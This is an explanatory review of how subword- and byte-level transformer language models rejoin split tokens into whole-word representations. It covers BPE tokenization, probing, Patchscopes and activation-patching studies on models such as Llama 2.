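# How subword- and byte-level transformers assemble words and phrases internally

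## Tokens, bytes and the units a model computes with

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the input and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. Most of these models work on subword tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of common words and word fragments. Fewer work on bytes, the values from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. Both kinds of model receive rare words, most names and most set phrases as several pieces.

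Researchers have found evidence that a transformer's layers rejoin the pieces into which text is split, so that one vector comes to represent a whole word, name or phrase. They call this detokenization, a term Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model's implicit vocabulary is the set of multi-token items that it represents as single units even though its tokenizer has no entry for them. How a network joins the pieces, and how much the original pieces still matter afterwards, are empirical questions.

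### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into a model's input and output units. The usual kind uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems at the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to translate any others.

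Their procedure first writes every word of a training text as a sequence of characters followed by an end-of-word mark. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, replaces the most frequent pair everywhere with one new symbol, and then counts again. Each such merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, so the designer sets the final vocabulary size by choosing the number of merges.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary containing "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the word-final "r". To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer splits it into "low" and a word-final "er". Because the order is fixed, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025)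 points out, each string has exactly one result, called its canonical tokenization.

The split into "low" and "er" matches English grammar only by chance, because the procedure counts pairs and has no information about meaning. Meta's Llama 2 models use BPE with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Their tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", where the first token also includes the space before the word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how little the tokens can have to do with the word, since none of them matches "north" or "east". The last token is also an unrelated English word meaning "behind a ship". Capitalization changes the split too, so "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four.

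A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point. Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries, four times as many, so it has room for more whole words. But the original procedure, for speed, never merges across a word boundary, so "Neil Young" needs at least two tokens at any vocabulary size. "Break a leg" needs at least three, and nobody could work out its meaning from the meanings of those tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a newer variant, SuperBPE, which does merge across word boundaries once its vocabulary has passed a set size.

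A byte-level model uses no merges. It works on the bytes of the text, usually in UTF-8, the standard encoding, which turns each character into one to four bytes (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024). An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so "northeastern" becomes twelve bytes, or thirteen with the space. The vocabulary shrinks to 256 entries, but the sequence gets longer. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) put a typical subword token at around four bytes, so the same text takes up about four times as many positions. Each byte also carries less information than a subword token. For example, the first and last letters of "northeastern" are the same byte, so both start from the same entry in the model's table of vectors.

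GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, uses "byte-level BPE", which according to *Between words and characters* (2021) applies the merges to raw bytes instead of characters. Despite the name, GPT-2 is a subword model, because each of its positions holds a merged token.

### Inside one transformer layer

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token. That vector is the position's first hidden state. Every layer then adds to it in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

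$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the hidden states of all positions after layer $\ell$. Both steps are additions, so a hidden state is the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The vector for "astern" therefore remains a term in the sum at its position through every layer, and it becomes unrecoverable only if later layers add something that cancels or obscures it.

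Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From its hidden state, each position computes a query, a key and a value. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ give a score, and the layer turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to one over $j$. Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Each head multiplies its sum by its own matrix, and the layer adds the results to the residual stream.

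The MLP works on one position at a time, using the same weights at each. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that usually expands it to many more dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the original size. Barez and colleagues write that, broadly, attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs mostly transform it and retrieve stored facts. In "northeastern", an MLP at the position of "astern" cannot respond to "n", "ort" or "he" until attention has brought information about them to that position. The MLP can then respond to the combination.

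After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts each final hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

### Why a whole word normally forms at its last piece

The condition $j \le i$ in the attention sum is the causal mask, which restricts position $i$ to information from itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed because during training the model predicts the next token at every position at once. Without it, each position could attend to the next token and copy it.

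For "northeastern" in Llama 2 the mask has this effect:

| Token at the position | Part of the word available there |
|---|---|
| "n" | n |
| "ort" | nort |
| "he" | northe |
| "astern" | northeastern |

The first three of the four positions never have access to the whole word, in any layer. At "he", the letters so far could still begin "northern" or "northerly". The position of "astern" is the first with access to all four pieces, so a vector for the whole word can form there without a guess. Later positions have access to all four pieces too, but the model has to predict whatever follows "northeastern" from the hidden state at "astern", so training favours having the word ready there. Feucht and colleagues make the same argument for names. At "Space", a model cannot bring in facts about Seattle's Space Needle, because the text may be about to mention "Space Jam" or a space station.

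They add that this is a tendency, not a strict rule. After "The", "E" and "iff", hardly anything but the Eiffel Tower can follow, so a model may already represent the tower before the last token of its name. Canonical tokenization can also provide clues about how a word ends. If a vocabulary has a single token for "northern", the pieces "n", "ort", "he" make "northern" unlikely, because the tokenizer would never have split the word this way.

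Depth also limits how a model can assemble a word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an attention head in layer 3 draws on earlier positions only as they stand at that same depth. Suppose layer 1 combines "n" and "ort" at the position of "ort". In layer 1, the position of "astern" can fetch only the raw pieces, but from layer 2 onward it can fetch the combination. A network may therefore collect all the pieces at the last position in one step, or build partial words at earlier positions and pass them on.

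### Input units and computed units

An input unit is the byte, character or subword token that an architecture assigns to one position. A computed unit is the span of text that a hidden state represents at a given layer. The two are the same at the bottom of the network but may differ in higher layers. For example, the input unit at the fourth position of "northeastern" is "astern" in every layer, but the computed unit there may become the whole word.

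Such regrouping changes the meaning of one vector but leaves the sequence length and the compute needed to run the model unchanged. A standard transformer keeps one hidden state per position from the first layer to the last, so "northeastern" fills four positions throughout, or thirteen in a byte-level model. Each layer still computes new hidden states at "n", "ort" and "he", and later positions can still attend to them. Some byte-level architectures do shorten the sequence by grouping bytes into chunks before the middle layers, but their designers build that grouping into the architecture.

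In a model without built-in chunks, the shape of the activations doesn't show which spans of text the vectors represent. Researchers have to determine this by experiment, and some experiments support much stronger claims than others.

### Three strengths of evidence

Saying that the vector at "astern" stands for "northeastern" can mean that an observer can read the word from the vector or, more strongly, that the model's later computation depends on the word being there. It can also mean that the word has replaced its pieces.

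Readability is the easiest to show. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as which word it contains, from hidden states alone. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in those states. Barez and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the model uses the information, since a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. A standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A small gap means that the probe's success reflects its own ability to fit labels more than what the model represents.

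The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which next tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. It works less well for multi-token words because its outputs are vocabulary entries. Barez and colleagues illustrate this problem in a related lens with the word "photoperiodism". A reader who sees only "photo" in the output cannot tell whether the vector holds that word or another.

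Patchscopes gets around this by having the model express the hidden state in words. The researcher copies the vector into a separate prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where it replaces the hidden state at the question mark, and the model then continues the text. The continuation can be several tokens long, so it can spell out "northeastern". But the model was not trained on transplanted vectors, so its output may misrepresent them.

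Probes and Patchscopes can also mislead about whether a model represents a whole word as a unit. Attention may have copied four separate traces to the position of "astern" without anything in the model having joined them. A probe, or a model that continues a Patchscopes prompt, could still name the word by joining the traces itself. A successful reading therefore does not show whether the original model held a unit or a bundle of pieces, and telling the two apart takes extra controls.

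Researchers have to intervene to show dependence. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, if copying the vector at the end of "northeastern" into a run on a sentence about something southwestern shifts the later predictions towards those for "northeastern", that vector carried something the later layers use. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures what gets worse. Roughly, patching tests whether an activation is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. A null result from ablation is weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Attention maps can't replace intervention either. Wang and colleagues found striking attention maps in their byte-level model but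 judged that the maps alone could not show whether the representations suffice for later computation.

Replacement is the most demanding claim, and Feucht and colleagues provide the best example of evidence for it. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to predict the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. The probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of multi-token words and named entities, but not at other positions. They call this effect erasure. Because the residual stream is a sum, a token's own vector does not fade by itself, so something must have overwritten it.

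Even so, erasure is weaker evidence that the whole word has replaced its pieces than the term suggests. When a linear probe fails, the pieces may survive in a form that it cannot detect. They also still have their own positions, at "n", "ort" and "he", where attention can retrieve them, so replacement at the last position does not mean replacement throughout the model. Erasure shows only that the pieces have become hard to read at one position, and it takes an intervention to show that later layers use the whole word instead.

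## Reading a whole word from the hidden state of its last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hidden state of the last token in a sequence shows that the tokens form a real word, and then whether it shows which word. They used the last token because it is the first position where the causal mask gives the model access to all the pieces. Most of their experiments use the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers.

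### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues drew 10,000 English words from the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of digitized books. Llama 2's tokenizer splits 53% of these words into two tokens, 37% into three and the rest into four. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens among the words but kept each token in a position where it normally occurs, so the "ing" of "directing", for example, stayed at the end.

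The probe is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the hidden states and labels of 80% of the items. For each remaining item, it finds the four closest stored hidden states and predicts their most common label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the probe does little better in the first layers. Its accuracy rises between layers 2 and 6, peaks at 89% at layer 13, and falls slightly after layer 20.

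The last tokens of words and nonwords come from the same pool, so the probe cannot tell them apart by the last token alone. It could still succeed if the hidden state reflected only how often neighbouring tokens occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues ran the probe on the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, such as the "h" in "unhappiness", which they give as "un", "h", "appiness". The tokens up to that point also occur together in real words, so co-occurrence should help the probe there too, but it reached only 61%.

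This control rules out the possibility that any familiar pair of tokens produces the effect. I would not conclude much more from it, because the last position differs from the one before it in other ways. In a three-token word, it follows two neighbouring pairs instead of one, so its hidden state can reflect more co-occurrence. The first two tokens of a nonword may also be the start of a real word, in which case there is nothing for the probe to detect yet. The control ties the signal to the complete sequence, but the signal could still measure how familiar that sequence is.

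The probe's mistakes fit either account. It classified "Unitarianism" as a nonword, and "quadruropic" and "nonwith" as words. Kaplan and colleagues report that the words it missed were often rare and complex, while the nonwords it accepted tended to resemble real words. The probe was even more accurate at separating real words from entries in the ARC Nonword Database, which look plausible to human readers, so its success does not depend on the nonwords looking obviously wrong.

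*Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) tests the same distinction on other models by comparing the output probability of a real word such as "sending" with that of a matched nonword such as "monding", each preceded only by a space. It concludes that subword models struggle with word learning. This is compatible with the probe's 89%, because a hidden state can contain a distinction that the model's output probabilities barely reflect.

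### Comparing split words with the input embeddings

To identify which word a hidden state represents, researchers need a vector to compare it with. If the word has its own vocabulary entry, they can use its row in the input embedding matrix, which stores a vector for each token. Kaplan and colleagues took such words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and split them at random into two to five tokens. "Cats", for example, became "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the article, then compared the hidden state at the word's last token with every row of the matrix.

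Leaving out normalisation, the word they read off at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{w}_\ell = \arg\max_{w}\; e_w \cdot h_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last piece and $e_w$ is the input embedding of vocabulary entry $w$. The reading succeeds if $\hat{w}_\ell$ is the original word. With 32,000 entries to choose from, this is a far harder test than telling words from nonwords.

The method is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding. The usual version shows likely next tokens, so after "cats" it might rank "and" or "are" highest even if the hidden state clearly represents "cats". The input embedding of "cats" is the vector the model starts from when "cats" is the current token, so a hidden state close to that vector is evidence that the state represents "cats".

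A dot product also favours entries with long vectors. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cosine similarity, which ignores length, on words split before a suffix, such as "eating" split into "eat" and "ing". The pattern across layers was nearly identical.

For the randomly split words, retrieval starts to rise after layer 4 and peaks above 80% at layer 15. The method retrieves 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. The tokenizer would not normally produce these splits. In training, for example, the model received "cats" as one token, yet its layers bring "ca" and "ts" close to the vector for that token.

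Kaplan and colleagues found similar trends and only slightly lower rates without the preceding text, so guessing the word from context cannot explain most of the result.

Retrieval falls again after layer 15, but the hidden state may still represent the word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift the hidden state towards predicting the next token. It could also represent the same word in a form further from the input embeddings, which this comparison would miss.

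They then introduced typos by swapping two adjacent letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. "Development" is a single token, but "develpoment" becomes "de", "vel", "p", "oment", and "develfopment" becomes "dev", "elf", "op", "ment". The hidden state at the last piece matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer, again around layer 15, and in 66% of cases in at least one layer. Joining the pieces in order gives the wrong spelling, so the model has to map the misspelling onto a familiar word, perhaps with some help from the context.

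### Having the model repeat a multi-token word

Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no row in the matrix, so Kaplan and colleagues used *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) for these. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced the input vector for X with the hidden state from the word's last token. They counted a success when the model wrote out the whole word.

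With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words. It repeated 77.4% of all the words with a vector from at least one layer. The patched vector entered at the model's input layer, which had only ever received embeddings from its own vocabulary, but a hidden state from layer 7 worked there much like a word's embedding.

The best layers come much earlier here than for the artificially split words, around 7 instead of 15. This doesn't show that naturally split words form sooner, because the tests differ. The embedding comparison succeeds only if the hidden state itself points in the right direction. In the repetition test, the vector passes through all 32 layers again, and these can finish assembling the word. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, computation after the patch can add information, so the patched vector need not contain everything in the output. However,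 the new prompt cuts off access to the original text, so any information from that text in the output must have come through the patched vector.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B. In each model, retrieval rises over the early layers, peaks and then declines, and the word/nonword probe follows a similar course. The models differ mainly in how high retrieval peaks, and Llama 3 and Mistral do better on typos and multi-token words. The multi-token scores can't be compared directly, because each tokenizer splits a different set of words. Llama 3's larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so the words it still splits are probably rarer and, if anything, harder to retrieve.

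### What the reading model adds

An example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell what came from the vector. They gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched the last token's hidden state into a prompt that elicits descriptions. Vectors from layers 1 and 2 produced a description of Wales, and the vector from layer 4 produced one of a royal title. The vector from layer 6 produced Diana's name, her dates, her marriage and her humanitarian work. The name must have come through the vector, since the new prompt did not contain it, but the biography may have come from the vector or from the layers that processed it.

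In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) separated these sources by using invented facts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of fictional people, including made-up countries, foods and sports, and patched its hidden states into a copy that had not been trained on them. The copy got none of the facts right. In a second test, they trained only the reading model. A faithful reading would now score zero, because the hidden states came from a model that had not been trained on the biographies. But the reading model still gave the right favourite food 38% of the time. Some of this may be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and the scoring accepted a correct answer from any of many attempts. Still, the results suggest that the answers often come from the reading model's own knowledge.

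This is less of a problem for the repetition test, where the model has to produce the word itself rather than a fact about it, and the same model produces and reads the vector. The model can hardly write "unhappiness" unless the vector carries something specific to that word. But the model has learned which tokens go together, so it could fill in the word from partial information or from separate traces of its pieces. The 77.4% result therefore does not establish that the original run had already formed a unit.

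Nonwords would make a useful control. If the model could repeat nonwords such as "quadruropic" from a single vector as reliably as real words, the test would measure how well attention copies pieces. Kaplan and colleagues do not report this comparison. The model failed to repeat 22.6% of the words in their test, which is weak evidence against pure copying, since those words also had pieces to copy.

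### When the model cannot repeat a word

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the words they never decoded may be missing from the model's inner lexicon, their name for the implicit vocabulary. Results on different kinds of text give this some support. When they used a similar prompt to choose words to add to the vocabulary, Llama 2 7B repeated 72.9% of the candidates from WikiText-103, 58.3% of those from biomedical abstracts, and only 16.0% of those from Arabic Wikipedia, although every Arabic candidate appeared at least 50 times in the test set.

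Mehta, Subramani and colleagues ran the test in fourteen languages in *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B failed on at least a third of the candidate words in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Smaller models did worse. Gaps in what a model has learned are a natural explanation for many of these failures.

The reading step can also fail because a model that drifts off the task may not repeat a word even when its hidden state represents the word well. Mehta and colleagues compared several sizes of a later model, Qwen3.5, and found that the number of tokens saved by adding decoded words generally rose with size but dipped at 4 billion parameters. In a small sample of Gujarati and Odia outputs, the 2-billion-parameter model kept to the repetition format nearly 90% of the time, but the 4-billion-parameter model did so only about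 65% of the time. The larger model often produced reasoning or unrelated text instead, which Mehta and colleagues tentatively attribute to its being trained to reason before answering.

I read the 22.6% as the share of words that this prompt failed to recover from Llama 2, not the share missing from the model's vocabulary. A different prompt, or a probe trained to decode the hidden states, might recover more words.

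### Similar vectors and similar predictions

A high retrieval rate does not show that the later layers use the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, come closer to showing this by relating the hidden state to what the model predicts next. They also split single-token words artificially, but they compare each split word with the same word left whole, using the cosine similarity between the two hidden states at layer 30 of Llama 2 7B. Comparing states from the same layer avoids the problem that a late hidden state may no longer resemble any input embedding.

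Across a pool of 8,933 words, they ranked the splits by similarity. In the top fifth, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the unsplit word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. For example, when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions are almost the same as after the whole word, and include "technology". The split into "advance" and "d" respects English grammar, but the predictions after it include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

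Busigin and Pinter report correlational and causal support for this link. But layer 30 is so near the output that similar hidden states should give similar predictions almost automatically. They acknowledge that low similarity does not prove failure, because a different vector could support the same later computation. Their measure also cannot cover words that the tokenizer normally splits, because these have no single-token version to compare with. These words include most of the rare words and names for which assembly matters most.

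The repetition test does cover those words, and it shows that the model's own layers can act on the vector. But the test uses a different prompt and inserts the vector at a layer where it would never normally occur. To find out whether the original run depends on the word, researchers have to intervene in that run, as Kaplan and colleagues did by removing the MLP outputs that matched the word.

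## How attention and MLP layers join the pieces of a word

Suppose a researcher splits "poor", which Llama 2 normally receives as one token, into "po" and "or". To recover the word at the second position, the model has to use attention to bring information about "po" there, then combine it with "or". The MLP probably does the combining, because it can respond to both pieces at once. Busigin and Pinter tested this in Llama 2 7B by copying the outputs of single components from one run into another. They found that the model joins two-token words mainly in Layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero.

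### Scoring a split word

Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the layer-30 similarity between a split word and the same word left whole:

$$\text{canonicity}(s) = \cos\big(h_{30}(s),\, h_{30}(w)\big)$$

Here $h_{30}(w)$ is the hidden state after Layer 30 when the model receives the word $w$ as one token, and $h_{30}(s)$ is the hidden state at the last piece of the split version $s$. In the main experiments, the model receives each version without a surrounding sentence.

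Busigin and Pinter chose Layer 30 by measuring, at every layer, how well the similarity correlated with agreement between the model's next-token predictions for the two versions. In all twelve models they tested, the correlation rose with depth, peaked near the second-to-last layer and fell at the last one. Canonicity averages 0.97 in the top fifth of splits, which usually keep the intact word's top prediction, and 0.65 in the bottom fifth, which usually lose it. The top prediction can therefore change even when the similarity is fairly high.

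Two splits of the same word can score very differently. "Shown" reaches 0.96 as "sh|own" but only 0.29 as "show|n".

### Swapping activations between two split words

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece, where the model assembles one word well and the other badly. For example, it succeeds with "po|or" and fails with "err|or", although both end in the same token. Any difference at the second position must therefore come from the first piece, and only attention can carry it there.

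They ran the model on "err|or" but replaced the output of Layer 1 attention at the second position with the output from the "po|or" run. Then they measured how close the final state came to the vector for "poor". Across all such pairs, the average similarity was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it, and 0.91 in the successful run itself. The share of the gap that the patch closed is

$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44} \approx 53\%$$

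The patch makes the model treat the "or" as the end of "poor", even though the text before it is still "err". Later layers can still attend to that "err", which probably explains part of the other 47%.

The second kind of pair shares the first piece, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". Here the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of the Layer 1 MLP closed 52%. Attention still brings in information from "fo", but it does so in both runs. Its outputs were already almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.948, so swapping them could hardly change anything. The runs diverge at the next step, where the MLP receives the signal from "fo" together with either "lder" or "od".

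Busigin and Pinter also checked that the patches change what the model predicts. The attention patch raised agreement with the whole word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% in the successful runs. The MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%, against 64.0%. Patches from an unrelated word such as "ta|ble" closed only 1% to 2% of these gaps, so the effect depends on which word the activation comes from.

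Attention to the preceding token is also common in ordinary text, so the result might have little to do with words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched between sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which share their second token just as the split-word pairs do. They scored this patch against the source run's own final state, because two words have no single-token version. On that measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for two-word sequences.

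The percentages still depend on the choice of pairs. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, argue that this is a general weakness of patching. In their example, GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year. Changing the comparison text from a range starting in "01" to one starting in "00" changed which attention heads looked specific to the task. Busigin and Pinter kept only pairs whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30 in Llama 2, so their 53% comes from comparing clear successes with clear failures. The effect on a typical split word may be different.

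### How attention selects the earlier pieces

Attention heads 24, 27 and 28 in Layer 1 carry most of the signal. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap. Its output depends almost entirely on the first piece of the word. For pairs of words that share the first piece, its outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.144 for words that start differently. In effect, the head sends nearly the same vector for "fo" whichever piece follows, and the MLP combines the pieces.

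The same layers also appear to join the pieces of words that the tokenizer itself splits. Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and compared how strongly the second token attends to the first with how strongly single-token words attend to the token before them. Attention was stronger for the split words in layers 1 and 2. It was weaker for them from layer 3 to layer 17, where attention to the first piece fell by up to about 90% from its early peak. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the pieces and then largely stops attending to them.

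An attention weight does not show how much the fetched information contributes, because the vector that the head multiplies by that weight may be small. Ferrando and Voita therefore measure how much each head contributes to each hidden state. On 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text, they looked for heads in Llama 2 7B that act mainly on the later pieces of words. To qualify, a head had to draw more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases, and contribute almost nothing at first pieces. They excluded heads that simply attend to the previous token. The remaining heads, which they call subword merging heads, are in the lower layers and are among the most important there. The results cover naturally split words in real sentences, but Ferrando and Voita measured the heads' contributions without intervening on them, so the results can't show that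 the model needs these heads.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same selection without running a model at all. They studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the hidden state is still a sum of two known parts: a vector $e$ for the token and a vector $p$ for its position. After they merge the constant parts of the normalisation step into the weights, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ in one head becomes

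$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from the query bias, and each $\sigma$ is a scaling factor from the normalisation. Multiplying this out gives six terms, each of which depends on tokens, positions or both.

The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another, regardless of position. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for every possible partner of a given token. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores, out of 50,257 candidates, to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They also tested how well each head's scores identify token pairs that are frequent in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.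 Head 7 scores 0.88. Head 1 scores 0.40 because it mostly gives high scores to copies of the current token.

The terms that depend only on position make nearby tokens score higher. One rises steadily towards the current position, and another rises and falls in waves. After the softmax, their sum puts most of the attention on the closest tokens. Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 behaved on real text as predicted from its weights. Together, the terms direct attention to nearby tokens that often form a word or name with the current one.

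This explains which tokens the first layer attends to, but not what the head copies from them or what the MLP does with it. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that something must weaken attention to neighbouring tokens when a token is already a whole word, since it has no pieces to collect. They could not identify what does this from the weights they studied.

### Words of three to six pieces

In a word of more than two pieces, information about the first piece can reach the last directly or through the positions between them. Busigin and Pinter tested this on pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first piece. They patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. Two-token words pass that mark at Layer 2, three-token words at Layer 5 and six-token words at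 Layer 6. The third piece adds about three layers, and each further piece adds less than one on average.

Distance matters as well as length. In three-token words that differ only in the middle piece, the hidden state reaches 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

Busigin and Pinter reversed the patch to test whether the middle positions take part. They ran the successful word and replaced the hidden states at its middle positions with those from the failed word. The tokens there are the same in both words, so the states can differ only in information already carried over from the first piece. Any damage at the last position therefore shows that this information was reaching it through the middle positions. Patching each middle position caused such damage over a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer later for each step to the right.

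Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity at the last position by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. These drops are larger than they look because canonicity never comes near zero here, and even splits like "err|or" score 0.44 against a different word. Much of the signal remains, though, so the last position probably also reads the first piece directly. In five-token words, the combined drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that when one middle position is replaced, the others partly compensate.

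### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models. In all of them, attention first passes on information from the earlier piece, and the MLPs combine it in the same layers or soon after. The number of layers this takes varies with how the model represents position. Models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their scores reflect the distance between tokens, take one to five layers. Models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, take five to ten. BLOOM falls in between. It uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

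| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed by patching after Layer 1 | 80% closed, two tokens | 80% closed, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B; Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B; Llama 2 7B; Gemma 2 2B | 52–83% | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 51% | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL; GPT-Neo 1.3B; OPT 1.3B and 6.7B | 2–26% | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

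No two models in the table differ only in position encoding, but some comparisons come close. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus. After Layer 1, the patch closes 83% of the gap in GPT-J, which uses rotary position encoding, and 4% in GPT-Neo, which does not. GPT-J is also several times larger, but size is an unlikely explanation, because the much smaller Pythia 410M behaves like GPT-J.

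Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token in a single step, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token is adjacent. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) supports the claim about relative position. It proves that a rotary head can learn to attend sharply to the previous token, and finds such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B.

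The second half is harder to reconcile with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small, which uses learned positions, attends mostly to nearby tokens from its first layer. That attention may be too spread out to single out one neighbour, or the slow step may come later, in the MLPs. Either way, the first layer is probably only the start of the process in GPT-2. In the two larger versions that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the hidden state after Layer 1 closes just 2.3% of the gap.

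### Does the MLP retrieve a stored word?

Busigin and Pinter agree with Kaplan and colleagues that the MLP combines the pieces of a word, but they disagree about how. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves a stored representation of the word, which would mean that the MLPs store the model's implicit vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter think it computes a new representation by applying a continuous transformation to the attention signal and the last token's own vector.

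Kaplan and colleagues adapted their test with misspelled words to compare the input embeddings with the output of each MLP instead of the hidden state. For 70% of the words, the output of at least one MLP matched the correctly spelled word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did. (Their introduction gives the figure as 85% of the words evaluated.) This order would be expected if the model retrieves the word, with an MLP adding the word's vector to the residual stream until that vector dominates.

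They then split words before a suffix, as in "eat|ing", and zeroed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. This affected about 5% of layers, yet the share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random made little difference.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test is partly circular. Kaplan and colleagues chose the outputs for their similarity to the word's embedding, then measured the hidden state's similarity to the same embedding. Subtracting a vector that points towards "eating" will make the sum point less towards "eating", whether or not the model uses that direction.

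Their second experiment avoids the circularity by scoring the model's answers. They split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 88% of the time when they removed nothing, 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country. So the matching outputs matter for answering the question. However, the random removals may have fallen in less important layers, and a stricter control would have removed random outputs from the same layers as the matching ones.

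Neither experiment shows that the model retrieved the vector from storage. An MLP that computed "eating" from "eat" and "ing" by a general rule would produce the same output, and removing it would do the same harm.

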